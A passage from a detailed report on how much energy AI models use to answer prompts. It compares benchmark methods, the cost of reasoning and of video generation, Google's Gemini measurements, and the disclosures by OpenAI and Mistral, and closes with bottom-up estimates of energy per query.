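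Energy benchmarks are also harder to compare because the load can change which model uses less energy. Microsoft's Phi-3 Small has nearly twice as many parameters as Phi-3 Mini, but Mini's KV cache takes three times as much memory, so fewer of its requests fit on the chip. In the ML.ENERGY team's 2025 tests on an A100, Small could use less energy than Mini once the batch was big enough.

Which number format uses less energy also depends on batch size. At batch sizes of 8 to 16, FP8 used more energy than BF16 in all seven of Chung and colleagues' comparisons, by a median of 30%. At batch sizes of 65 to 256, it used less in 11 of 12. Yang and Armour, who kept their servers full, found that FP8 cut energy use by about a quarter with almost no change in test scores. A company could easily pick the wrong model for a busy server if it relied on a ranking based on one request at a time.

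The choice of chip has less effect on how models rank by energy use. Yang and Armour ran the same models on four kinds of machine under full load. The least efficient machine used about four times as much total energy as the most efficient, but the models ranked in nearly the same order on all four. ML.ENERGY's approach is therefore the better guide to both the ranking and the amount of energy for chatbots and other shared services, while AI Energy Score's is better for a single user at home.

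### How much more energy reasoning uses

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and many can run with this feature on or off. AI Energy Score added them to its second version in December 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that reasoning models used 30 times more energy on average over 1,000 prompts than models that lacked the feature or had it switched off. A day earlier, a nearly identical article, Bloomberg Government's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025), gave the multiple as 100 instead of the project's figure of 30.

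Other tests have found anything from 3.7 to several hundred:

| Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Energy Score, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, one request at a time on H100 | 0.018 Wh | 9.5 Wh | 514 |
| ML.ENERGY, average across models, B200 | 0.05 Wh for 717 tokens | 1.28 Wh for 6,988 tokens | 25 |
| Yang and Armour, 44 pairs, full servers | Same model and questions | Same model and questions | 3.7 |

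The figure of 514 is so high mainly because the ordinary answers are so short. With 0.018 Wh, a model of Phi-4's size can write only a few dozen tokens, far fewer than in a normal chat.

ML.ENERGY compares general conversation with reasoning on graduate-level science questions. The reasoning answers are ten times as long, and each token also takes more energy, partly because fewer long answers fit in a batch. Qwen 3 32B used 0.151 joules per token in conversation and 0.312 in reasoning. When Chung and colleagues held the batch at 128 requests for both tasks, a reasoning token still took 1.5 times as much energy as a conversation token.

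Yang and Armour changed only the reasoning setting. Even with reasoning off, a model may write several paragraphs to solve a mathematics problem, so the difference is smaller. Their limits on answer length also lowered the multiple, because 17% of answers with reasoning hit the limit, compared with 3% of those without. Of these figures, 3.7 is the closest to the increase when a user switches reasoning on for a hard question, while 25 is closer to the difference between a casual chat and a hard problem.

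The extra energy doesn't always improve the answers. Switching reasoning on raised the average test score by a median of 4.5 points out of 100, but the score fell in 8 of the 44 pairs. Many of these drops happened because answers were cut off, particularly in Alibaba's Qwen models.

### Images and video

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and refine it in a series of steps. Each step processes the whole image, so the number of steps can affect energy use more than the number of parameters. In Chung and colleagues' tests, Hunyuan-DiT, with 1.5 billion parameters and 50 steps, used more energy per image than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion parameters and 28 steps. Across all the image models they tested, energy varied by a factor of 20.

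AI Energy Score's leaderboard lists 0.19 to 1.64 Wh of GPU energy per image, measured in February 2025 on models that are now old. Stable Diffusion XL is at the top of that range. Batching affects these figures less than those for text. The ML.ENERGY team found that a diffusion model runs a GPU close to its maximum power, and that a service can generate fewer images than text answers at once because each image takes so long.

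Generating video takes far more energy than generating text. On B200 chips at their most efficient settings, the open models that Chung and colleagues tested used between 7 and 322 Wh per clip (26 kJ to 1.16 MJ). The highest figure is for HunyuanVideo, which generated 129 frames at 720p, or about five seconds of video at 24 frames a second. That clip used about as much energy as 6,000 average chat answers in the same study. Length and resolution account for much of the range. CogVideoX 1.5, with 5 billion parameters, used more energy than the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1, largely because its video had a higher resolution.

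Models that take images or video as input and produce text also use more energy than text-only models. Adding an image to the prompt raised energy per output token by a factor of 1.1 to 5.2, and adding a video raised it by a factor of 1.3 to 15. Part of the increase came from the host processor, which has to cut images into pieces before the model can process them. In tests of a small Qwen model, the host processor was too slow to keep the GPU busy, so a faster GPU would have been idle for even more of the time.

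### Whole servers and very large models

MLPerf Power, an industry benchmark, uses precise external meters to measure the power use of entire systems, from small devices to data-centre servers. The systems must also meet accuracy requirements, so a manufacturer can't save energy by letting the answers get worse. This makes the benchmark strong for comparing hardware. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *TokenPowerBench* that it mostly covers single servers and fairly small models, and that the meters are expensive.

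TokenPowerBench, an open-source benchmark, measures power with sensors that servers already have. It reads GPU power through NVML, processor and memory power through Intel's built-in counters, and total power from the server's management controller or the rack's power unit. It can run a model across several machines, which Llama 3.1 405B requires because its weights need at least 780 gigabytes of memory. In tests on eight servers with four H100s each, GPUs typically accounted for over 60% of total energy use.

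TokenPowerBench also labels each power reading as prefill or decode and totals the energy of each stage separately. This works well for long prompts in a simple test. But a short prompt's prefill can finish in less than 100 milliseconds, which is shorter than the interval between updates of an A100's power sensor. On a busy server, some requests are in prefill while others are in decode, so a single power reading covers both.

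### Energy per correct answer

Yang and Armour also divided the energy each model used on a test by the number of questions it got right. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for secondary-school students, the 29 configurations that scored at least 80% used between 1.5 and 50 Wh of GPU energy per correct answer.

The 1.5 Wh result came from gpt-oss-120b at its medium reasoning setting on one RTX PRO 6000, and the 50 Wh result came from GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on eight H100s. Both the models and the machines contribute to this 33-fold range, but most of it probably comes from the models, since running the same models on different machines changed energy use by about fourfold. These figures cover only GPU energy on full servers. Google's total for its live service is about 1.7 times the energy of its active accelerators,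 and at that ratio the range would be 2.6 to 85 Wh.

High accuracy didn't require high energy use. Within each five-point band of AIME scores between 40% and 90%, the most energy-intensive configuration used 12 to 36 times as much energy per correct answer as the least energy-intensive. On the full set of seven tests, IBM's Granite 4.2 30B with reasoning used 27 times as much energy as Google's Gemma 4 26B without reasoning and scored slightly lower.

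The study also tested whether simpler numbers could replace measured energy. Parameter count did poorly, even when the researchers counted only active parameters, since many recent models are mixtures of experts that use only some of their parameters for each token. Ranking configurations by active parameters gave a correlation with the energy ranking of only 0.28 to 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. Chung and colleagues' measurements suggest that one reason is that GPUs must hold all of a model's parameters, including the inactive ones. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with 3 billion active parameters used 3.56 times less energy per token than an ordinary 32-billion-parameter one. But a 235-billion-parameter version with 22 billion active used more than the 32-billion-parameter model because it needed extra GPUs.

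The number of tokens a model generated was a better guide to energy use, with a correlation of 0.70 to 0.79, but it still put 18 to 24% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors were large. Two Gemma models generated almost the same number of tokens on the same desktop GPU, but one used 23 times as much energy. Much of the correlation comes from the split between reasoning and ordinary configurations. Within either group, differences in energy per token mattered about as much as differences in token count.

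Energy per token varies even for one model on one machine. When Yang and Armour had four models generate up to 128,000 tokens, each token in the last 8,000-token stretch took 2 to 4.9 times as much energy as one in the first. The growing caches left room for fewer simultaneous requests, while the GPUs still drew nearly full power.

The limit on answer length can also change the ranking. Raising it above 32,000 tokens improved scores on the 2026 AIME by 7 to 25 points and multiplied energy use by 1.1 to 6.1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came last of the four models at 32,000 tokens and first at the highest limit. Energy per correct answer is therefore hard to interpret unless the publisher also states the limit.

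## What companies have disclosed about live services

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Google each published an energy or carbon figure for a single use of their live chatbots. OpenAI gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, Mistral gave 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent for a 400-token answer, and Google gave 0.24 Wh for a median Gemini text prompt. Google explained its method in far more detail than the other two.

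### How Google metered its prompts

Elsworth and colleagues, who work at Google, measured the machines behind the Gemini app. Each machine has a host tray, with an ordinary processor and memory, and one or more trays of accelerators. The procedure has five steps:

1. List every language model that serves the app, including the supporting models that route prompts or rank and classify text.
2. Use records of computing jobs to find the machines that run each model.
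3. Meter each machine's power at its power supplies, and log how long the machine is assigned to the model and how much of that time it is idle.
4. Multiply power by time, then by the PUE of the data-centre campus.
5. Divide the energy by the number of user prompts the model handled in the same period, which is at least a day.

Metering at the power supplies covers the host as well as the accelerators, unlike the GPU sensors that most benchmarks use. Google then separates the energy with four formulas:

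*total = average power × assigned time × PUE*

*overhead = average power × assigned time × (PUE − 1)*

*idle = idle power × idle time*

*active = total − overhead − idle*

It divides the active energy between accelerators and host in proportion to the power each draws.

Suppose a machine draws 5 kilowatts on average over 24 hours, including 5 idle hours at 2.2 kilowatts. The PUE is 1.1, the accelerators take 70% of the power, and the machine answers 550,000 prompts that day. These invented numbers come out close to Google's results for May 2025:

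| Component | Example machine, one day | Example, per prompt | Google, per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 76.3 kWh | 0.139 Wh | 0.14 Wh |
| Active host processor and memory | 32.7 kWh | 0.059 Wh | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines | 11 kWh | 0.020 Wh | 0.02 Wh |
| Facility overhead | 12 kWh | 0.022 Wh | 0.02 Wh |
| Total | 132 kWh | 0.24 Wh | 0.24 Wh |

The host uses 30% of the energy consumed by active machines, a larger share than the laboratory study of polite messages to chatbots would suggest. Idle machines use about a tenth of the total energy, but this figure excludes spare capacity on active machines. When a machine processes a half-empty batch, the energy attributable to its spare capacity is counted under accelerators and host.

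The paper doesn't explain how Google combines the energy of a small routing model with that of the large model that answers the same prompt. If Google counts each model's energy separately, one prompt is counted several times and the small models lower the median.

### The lower figure of 0.10 Wh

Google also calculated that the narrower methods common in earlier studies would have given a figure of 0.10 Wh. Counting only the active accelerators lowers the main figure from 0.24 to 0.14 Wh, and using data only from the 10% of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt lowers it further to 0.10 Wh. Google chose these data centres to imitate a benchmark on a very busy server, although some may simply have received shorter prompts.

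For the same data centres, the paper lists 0.04 Wh for the host, 0.02 Wh for idle machines and 0.01 Wh for overhead. With everything included, a prompt there used about 0.17 Wh, so the choice of data centres affects the result even when the measurement boundary stays the same.

In *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, Google's announcement of the study, Vahdat and Dean (2025) call 0.10 Wh "an optimistic scenario at best". They attribute the figure to counting only active accelerators and don't mention the selection of data centres. Google's chip-only figure for its whole fleet is 0.14 Wh.

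### What "median" means here

Google ranks its models by average energy per prompt, then counts prompts up the list until it reaches half of the total. Its published figure for the median prompt is the average for the model that handled that halfway prompt. A reader would probably assume instead that Google had ranked all prompts individually by energy use and taken the middle one.

Suppose an app handles 100 prompts with three models:

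| Model | Prompts | Energy used by each prompt | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | 0.08 Wh | 0.08 Wh |
| Medium | 60 | 0.10 Wh for 54 short prompts, 1.50 Wh for 6 long ones | 0.24 Wh |
| Large | 10 | 4 Wh | 4 Wh |

The 50th prompt belongs to the medium model, so Google's method gives 0.24 Wh, although no prompt in the example uses that amount. The true median is 0.10 Wh and the mean is 0.57 Wh. If the long prompts on the medium model used twice as much energy, Google's method would give 0.39 Wh and the true median would stay at 0.10 Wh. If prompts on the large model used ten times as much, neither Google's figure nor the true median would change.

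Elsworth and colleagues chose a median because a few prompts use a disproportionate share of the energy. Some are very long, while others go to models that run on underused machines. These outliers vary a lot over time, which would make a mean unstable. Mytton accepts this reasoning in a review of the paper, *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, but argues that publishing percentiles and energy per token would make the result easier to compare. Without percentiles, the median could hide the most energy-intensive uses.

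Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* (2025) multiplies the median of 0.24 Wh by 400 million prompts a day, as if it were a mean, to get about 35 gigawatt-hours a year. In the three-model example, the same calculation would undercount the energy by more than half.

### What Google left out

Google's figure is hard to apply to other services, mainly because Google did not publish token counts. At 0.24 Wh per answer, a service that produces 100 tokens uses ten times as much energy per token as one that produces 1,000. Mytton notes that the paper never precisely defines a prompt, and Hugging Face asks whether the figure includes web searches. Mytton still considers the approach practical because it covers the mix of prompts that people actually send instead of measuring one model at a fixed length.

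The study covers text prompts in the Gemini app. It leaves out image and video generation, the AI answers in Google Search, and the developer API. Mytton asks whether it includes data centres that other companies run for Google, such as the one used for its London cloud region.

The measurement excludes data storage and training, which Elsworth and colleagues leave to future work. It also excludes users' devices and the internet connection, because Google doesn't control them. Google considers the energy used by networks inside its data centres negligible for a text prompt, but Mytton points out that the company gives no upper limit.

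Other critics object to the emphasis on a single prompt. Google compares 0.24 Wh to watching television for less than nine seconds, which The Decoder called "classic PR" because the environmental impact comes from billions of prompts a day. Hugging Face argues that publishing energy per prompt without the total can amount to greenwashing, since the total can grow while each prompt uses less energy. Elsworth and colleagues acknowledge that the number of users makes the total important, but they don't publish the number of prompts.

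Google publishes its company-wide electricity use. It rose 37% in 2025, according to *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026). That total includes Search, YouTube, cloud customers and model training, so nobody outside the company can work out how much of the increase came from Gemini prompts.

Google acknowledges that no independent party has verified its data. Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the measurements because, according to Hugging Face, Google's own accelerators (TPUs) have no public equivalent of the tool that reads an Nvidia chip's power sensor. The study is still the best available evidence on a large chatbot service, since Google metered the actual machines under real traffic. It is weak evidence about other companies' services, or about Gemini after May 2025.

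### The 33-fold fall

Google reports that the energy used by its median text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) gives the May 2024 figure as 7.91 Wh, more than twice the 3 Wh that the researcher Alex de Vries estimated for a ChatGPT prompt in 2023. OpenAI now dismisses de Vries's estimate as out of date.

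Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines, which multiply to about 32. The model changes they list include mixture-of-experts designs, quantization, distillation and speculative decoding. Distillation uses a large model to train a smaller one, such as Gemini Flash. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens, which a large model then checks together. Smaller models also allow larger batches. Elsworth and colleagues don't report how much each change contributed to the factor of 23.

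Some of the fall may come from moving prompts to smaller models. In the three-model example, if 25 prompts moved from the medium model to the small one, the small model would handle 55 of the 100 and the published figure would drop from 0.24 to 0.08 Wh, although neither model had become more efficient. Such a shift does save energy if the small model answers those prompts well. But the 33-fold fall does not show that the same model now uses a thirty-third of the energy for the same work, or that the energy used by long prompts fell by the same factor.

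Google also warns that the figure can change with the models in use and with people's behavior. Its comparison doesn't hold the length or difficulty of prompts constant. If people asked shorter questions in 2025, that would account for part of the 33-fold fall, and if they asked harder ones, the technical improvement would be greater than 33-fold.

### OpenAI's sentence and Mistral's assessment

OpenAI's figure comes from a parenthesis in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman. He wrote that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours" (quoted in Willison, 2025), which he compared to what an oven uses in a little over a second. Altman didn't name a model, define a query, describe a measurement boundary or say whether OpenAI had metered the energy or calculated it.

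A year later, OpenAI still had not published energy benchmarks for its own models, according to its help page *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025), last updated in June 2026. Instead of Altman's figure, the page cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of about 0.3 Wh for a typical query to GPT-4o, an older model. The two numbers are close, but this only weakly supports Altman's, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether his figure covers the same equipment or the same kind of query.

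Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports a life-cycle assessment of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. Mistral worked on the assessment with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's environment agency, ADEME, and two other consultancies reviewed it. A 400-token answer from Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, causes 1.14 grams of emissions. This figure includes electricity for the whole server and its cooling, plus a share of the emissions from manufacturing the hardware, but excludes users' devices.

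Mistral calls the result a first approximation. GPU manufacturing accounts for a significant part of the emissions, but no reliable inventory of manufacturing emissions exists, so the assessment uses approximate figures for them.

Mistral's figure of 1.14 grams also excludes training. According to Hugging Face, Mistral has stated that training made up 95% of the model's emissions so far. If so, spreading the training emissions over the answers already given would raise the figure twentyfold, to about 23 grams per answer. This higher figure would fall as people used the model more, so it depends heavily on when the company calculates it.

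### Why the three figures can't be ranked

| | OpenAI | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.34 Wh | 0.24 Wh | Not published |
| Emissions | Not published | 0.03 g | 1.14 g |
| Functional unit | "Average query" | Average for the model handling the median text prompt | One answer |
| Answer length | Not published | Not published | 400 tokens |
| Equipment included | Not published | Machines, idle capacity and facility overhead, plus hardware manufacture in the emissions figure | Servers, cooling and hardware manufacture |
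| Outside review | None published | None | Two consultancies |

Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh is about 1.4 times Google's 0.24 Wh. If Altman's figure covers only accelerators, it is comparable to Google's accelerator figure of 0.14 Wh, and the ratio rises to 2.4. If it is a true mean for all the equipment, it is comparable to Google's mean, which Google hasn't published. The service in the three-model example has a "median" of 0.24 Wh but a mean of 0.57 Wh, so Gemini could use more energy per prompt than ChatGPT on average, even though its published figure is lower.

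Mistral's emissions per answer are 38 times Google's, but this comparison is also unreliable. Google lowers its figure to account for its purchases of clean electricity, while Mistral uses the emissions of the local grid. This difference alone accounts for a factor of almost three. The answers may also differ greatly in length, and Google's data come from a mix of models while Mistral's come from one.

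Mistral's emissions figure can't be converted precisely into energy, because Mistral doesn't publish the carbon intensity of its electricity or how much of the 1.14 grams comes from making hardware. If electricity caused all 1.14 grams, the answer would have used 2.9 Wh on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 23 Wh on one that emits 50. Subtracting the hardware emissions would lower both estimates.

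Hugging Face graded the three disclosures on their methods and transparency, giving Mistral a B, Google a B− and OpenAI a D. It concluded that none of the companies had given enough detail for a valid comparison. The companies would have to measure energy for the same equipment, use the same kind of average, and report the input and output token counts.

### Who has published what in 2026

Google hasn't replaced its figure from May 2025. Its mid-2026 web page, *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, still advertises the 33-fold fall over "a 12 month period" and gives the dates only in a footnote. Google's 2026 environmental report also repeats the claim, according to The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*.

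In March 2026, Earth911 found that OpenAI and Google were the only companies in its guide to have published energy use per query. Anthropic, xAI, Microsoft, Apple and Perplexity had published nothing comparable. The estimate by Oviedo and colleagues came from Microsoft researchers, but it is based on a model of large AI systems on H100 servers and includes no data from Copilot.

Company-wide reporting varies just as much. *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026) reported in August that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft publish their total emissions, while OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) do not. Anthropic was working with Watershed to measure its company-wide footprint. According to *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO* (Worland, 2026), Anthropic was still saying little about the climate effects of its growth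 when it went public in November, although it is relying on gas to power its planned data centres.

*Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) examines the emissions tools that Amazon, Google and Microsoft give their cloud customers. As of October 2026, none showed emissions for individual AI models. Google's tool comes closest, because it lists the Gemini API as a separate product. No major provider publishes inference energy per token.

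### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must make this documentation available to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models, and to national authorities. They don't have to show it to customers or the public.

The duty may not cover inference. Llopis-Garcia reads it as mainly about training, because it appears in a list of information about the model's development, directly after training time and computing power. A company that doesn't know the energy use may also estimate it from the computing resources used, which suits a finished training run better than a live service. But the text refers to the energy consumption "of the model" without limiting it to training, while another part of the Act explicitly names training where only training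 is covered. The European Commission can specify how companies must measure energy consumption. The EU left this duty unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026.

California's climate disclosure law, SB 253, covers companies' total emissions, which wouldn't reveal the energy use of one prompt even if the totals were complete. It applies to companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue. Raimonde and Maxwell reported that these companies would have to start disclosing emissions from their own operations and purchased energy in November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing, so they may be able to classify most of their emissions as supply chain emissions, which the law isn't expected to cover until 2027. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) adds that a recent federal appeals court ruling could make it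 harder to track AI's full carbon footprint.

Senator Markey and Representative Beyer introduced a federal bill in March 2026 that would require data centres to report their energy use and environmental effects, according to *Vals Environmental Impacts Report* (Fowler, Almatov and Fein, 2026). Reports on whole data centres would still combine the energy used by many services.

European rules put more pressure on the companies that buy AI services. Those with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover must report significant emissions from their supply chains where climate change is material to their business. From 2027, under revised standards, they are also expected to list purchased cloud and data-centre services separately where applicable. AI providers don't have to give customers an emissions figure for each token or request. Llopis-Garcia finds that companies currently either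 leave AI out of their accounts or estimate its emissions from what they spend.

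## Estimating energy from model size, hardware and throughput

When a company publishes no energy data, outsiders can estimate a model's energy use from its likely size, the chips it probably runs on, their power draw and the length of its answers. These bottom-up estimates have ranged from 0.3 Wh to more than 30 Wh for a short chatbot query. Chip makers publish power ratings, so the estimates differ mostly in how many seconds of chip time they assume each answer takes.

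### The 3 Wh figure

For about two years, the usual figure for a ChatGPT query was 3 Wh. It comes from de Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, a short commentary in the journal Joule. De Vries divided an estimate of ChatGPT's daily electricity use by an estimate of its daily requests:

*564 MWh ÷ 195 million requests ≈ 2.9 Wh per request*

Both numbers originated in Patel and Ahmad (2023), *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They assumed that 13 million people each received 15 responses a day, for a total of 195 million responses. They calculated that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers with eight Nvidia A100 chips each. If every server drew its maximum of 6.5 kilowatts, together they would use 564 megawatt-hours a day.

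The 2.9 Wh estimate depends on the chip time per response, which works out at 12.8 seconds on one A100, and not on the number of requests. Patel and Ahmad started from the computing needed for one response and scaled it up, so twice as many users would have meant twice as many servers and the same estimate.

De Vries also reached 3 Wh by multiplying Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh per search by ten, since Alphabet's chairman had said that an exchange with a language model probably costs ten times as much as a keyword search. This calculation adds little support, because the chairman was talking about money and the energy figure was 14 years old.

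A higher figure in the same commentary, 8.9 Wh for an AI-assisted Google search, comes from mismatched search volumes. Patel and Ahmad estimated that Google would need 512,821 servers to add a ChatGPT-like answer to every search. De Vries calculated that these servers would use 80 gigawatt-hours a day and divided that by 9 billion daily searches. But Patel and Ahmad had sized the servers for 320,000 searches a second, or 27.6 billion a day. Dividing by that number gives 2.9 Wh again.

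The 3 Wh figure is too high for a typical query mainly because Patel and Ahmad assumed 2,000 tokens per response, or about 1,500 words. SemiAnalysis later counted the tokens in 84 real answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot and found about 350 per answer, including tokens the user doesn't see. Scaling the estimate to that length gives 0.5 Wh.

The inputs to the 2023 figure imply batching, although Oviedo and colleagues describe it as an estimate without batching. A model with 175 billion parameters needs about 700 trillion operations to write 2,000 tokens. Patel and Ahmad assumed that the chips were idle half the time, which leaves 6.4 seconds of active chip time per response and a rate of 109 trillion operations a second. That is about a third of an A100's 16-bit peak, whereas a chip serving one user at a time reaches less than 1% of its peak.

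De Vries wrote "at most" 2.9 Wh because servers rarely draw their maximum power, but many people who repeated the number dropped those words. The figure also left out cooling, so it wasn't a strict upper limit. It may still have been reasonable for its time. *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?* (Sustainability by Numbers, 2025) points out that Google's reported 33-fold fall in energy per prompt implies a similar order of magnitude for Gemini in 2024. This is only loose support, since Gemini is a different service on different chips.

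### Epoch AI's calculation

In early 2025, Epoch AI redid the estimate for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, and got 0.3 Wh. The calculation has five steps:

1. Guess the model's size. Epoch AI thought GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two. It took the high end, 400 billion, and assumed that a quarter are active for each token, which gives 100 billion.
2. Count the operations. Each active parameter needs about two per token, so a token takes 200 billion.
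3. Multiply by the length of the answer. At 500 tokens, the total is 100 trillion operations.
4. Divide by the chip's speed. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Epoch AI assumed that it achieves 10% of that in practice, so the answer takes about one second of one chip's time.
5. Multiply by power. Including its share of the server and building, an H100 accounts for up to 1,500 watts. At 70% of that, one second uses about 1,050 joules, or 0.3 Wh.

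Because the calculation only multiplies and divides, the effect of changing one assumption is easy to see:

| Assumption | Epoch AI's value | Energy if the value doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 0.59 Wh |
| Output tokens | 500 | 0.59 Wh |
| Maximum power per chip, with overhead | 1,500 watts | 0.59 Wh |
| Average share of maximum power | 70% | 0.42 Wh at the limit of 100% |
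| Peak speed of the chip | 989 trillion operations a second | 0.15 Wh |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 10% | 0.15 Wh |

Epoch AI says it leaned towards high values. Its assumed 500-token response, for instance, is nearly twice the average length in the chatbot conversations it cites. It says other assumptions about model size, text length and hardware utilisation could lower the result to about 0.1 Wh or raise it to between 1 and 4 Wh.

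Utilisation, the share of peak speed that a chip achieves, is the least certain input. Epoch AI inferred it partly from prices. If H100s rent for $2 an hour and run at peak speed, a million tokens from Llama 3.1 405B should cost about 22 cents. Providers charged $3.50 on average. If they made no profit, their chips were running at about 6% of peak, which Epoch AI rounded to 10%. If they did make a profit, utilisation would be higher and each token would use less energy.

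The price calculation also uses the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice its 16-bit speed, while the energy calculation applies the 10% to the 16-bit speed. Applying the 10% to the 8-bit speed instead would halve the energy estimate to 0.15 Wh. Applying the unrounded 6% to the 8-bit speed would give 0.23 Wh, so the rounding and the mismatch partly cancel out.

The tenfold drop from the 2023 figure breaks down as follows:

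| Input | 2023 estimate | Epoch AI | Energy falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 2,000 | 500 | 4 |
| Active parameters | 175 billion | 100 billion | 1.75 |
| Operations per second per chip, including idle time | 55 trillion | 99 trillion | 1.8 |
| Power per chip | 813 watts | 1,050 watts | 0.77 |
| Energy per query | 2.9 Wh | 0.3 Wh | 9.8 |

The largest part of the drop comes from assuming a shorter answer, which corrects the description of a typical query and doesn't reflect better technology. Epoch AI also interprets the 2023 estimate as including 4,000 input tokens per query. If so, the older chips were doing more work than the third row accounts for.

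Epoch AI's estimates rise steeply for long inputs, to about 2.5 Wh with 10,000 input tokens and almost 40 Wh with 100,000, because it assumes that prefill work grows with the square of the input length. Epoch AI notes that Google had probably found ways to avoid this growth, since it already offered inputs of a million tokens or more, but that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether GPT-4o used such methods.

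### Calculating from throughput

Counting operations has a basic drawback. Memory speed usually limits decode, so the number of operations says little about how long the work takes, and the utilisation figure has to absorb the difference. Oviedo and colleagues, whose paper appeared in Joule in 2026, avoid this by starting from measured throughput. Without its multiplier for future efficiency gains, their equation is:

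*energy per query (Wh) = PUE × server power (kW) × output tokens ÷ throughput (tokens per second) ÷ 3.6*

The 3.6 converts kilojoules to watt-hours. Suppose a server with eight H100s draws 7.14 kilowatts, 70% of its maximum, and writes 2,000 tokens a second for all its users together. A 300-token answer takes up 0.15 seconds of the server's time. At a PUE of 1.2:

*1.2 × 7.14 × 300 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 0.36 Wh*

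The estimate needs a throughput figure, and published figures differ. For Llama 3.1 405B on eight H100s, with 500 input and 2,000 output tokens, Oviedo and colleagues list published results of 2,050 and 3,662 tokens a second. The same 300-token answer would take 0.35 Wh at the first speed and 0.20 Wh at the second.

Throughput also reflects the energy used to process the input, since a server that spends longer on input has less time to generate output. With 5,000 input and 500 output tokens, the model's throughput drops to between 480 and 579 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer takes 2.1 to 2.5 Wh.

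Their throughput data also show that active parameters can be a poor predictor of energy use. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters, less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's, and Epoch AI expected DeepSeek's models to use less energy per token than GPT-4o. Yet with 500 input and 2,000 output tokens, DeepSeek-R1 generated only 1,300 tokens a second on ten H100s. The serving software for such a new design was probably still immature, but an estimate based only on the number of operations would have missed the low throughput.

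### What the simulation found

Because the exact power, PUE and answer length of a closed service are unknown, Oviedo and colleagues ran their equation 10,000 times for each of five open models, drawing these values at random each time. Server power mostly fell between 40% and 90% of the maximum. The median answer was 300 tokens long, and half of the answers were between 129 and 618 tokens. They estimated the throughput for each length with a formula fitted to published results for H100 servers.

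| Model | Median energy per ordinary query | Middle half of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.06 Wh | 0.03 to 0.11 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.09 Wh | 0.05 to 0.17 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.39 Wh | 0.19 to 0.68 Wh |
| Three models above 200 billion parameters | 0.31 Wh | 0.16 to 0.60 Wh |

The last row pools Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra. Oviedo and colleagues use this pool to represent large commercial models. For outputs about 15 times longer, such as those of reasoning models, the pooled median rises to 3.91 Wh, and half of the queries use between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh.

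The estimate for long outputs is probably too low. Estimated energy rises by a factor of 13 as the median output grows from 300 to 5,000 tokens, which implies that each token takes less energy in a long answer than in a short one. Yang and Armour measured real servers and found that each token takes more energy in a long answer. The simulation keeps throughput constant for long outputs, and Oviedo and colleagues acknowledge that this likely underestimates the energy those outputs use.

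The main result of 0.31 Wh is also for servers that are always busy. To scale up to a whole service, Oviedo and colleagues multiply by 1.31 to cover quiet hours, spare servers and networking, which would raise the result to about 0.41 Wh.

They estimate that a billion ordinary queries a day would need 0.73 gigawatt-hours, a mean of 0.73 Wh each. Without the factor of 1.31, the mean is 0.56 Wh, still nearly twice the median. If a tenth of the queries had long outputs, the daily total would rise to 1.7 gigawatt-hours.

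The energy figure for processing input is approximate, because the researchers assumed 500 input tokens for every query. When they counted those tokens explicitly, the median changed by less than 6.5%. With 5,000 input tokens, processing the input used most of the energy in queries with short answers. Mytton considers the paper useful for correcting bad estimates per query but not "a universal model for every AI workload", since agents and long documents use additional energy that it doesn't cover.

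Oviedo and colleagues compared their results with measurements of the same open models, and nearly all the measurements fell within the middle half of the simulated queries. This test is lenient because that range is about fourfold and mostly reflects differences in answer length, whereas each measurement is an average or median for a set of queries.

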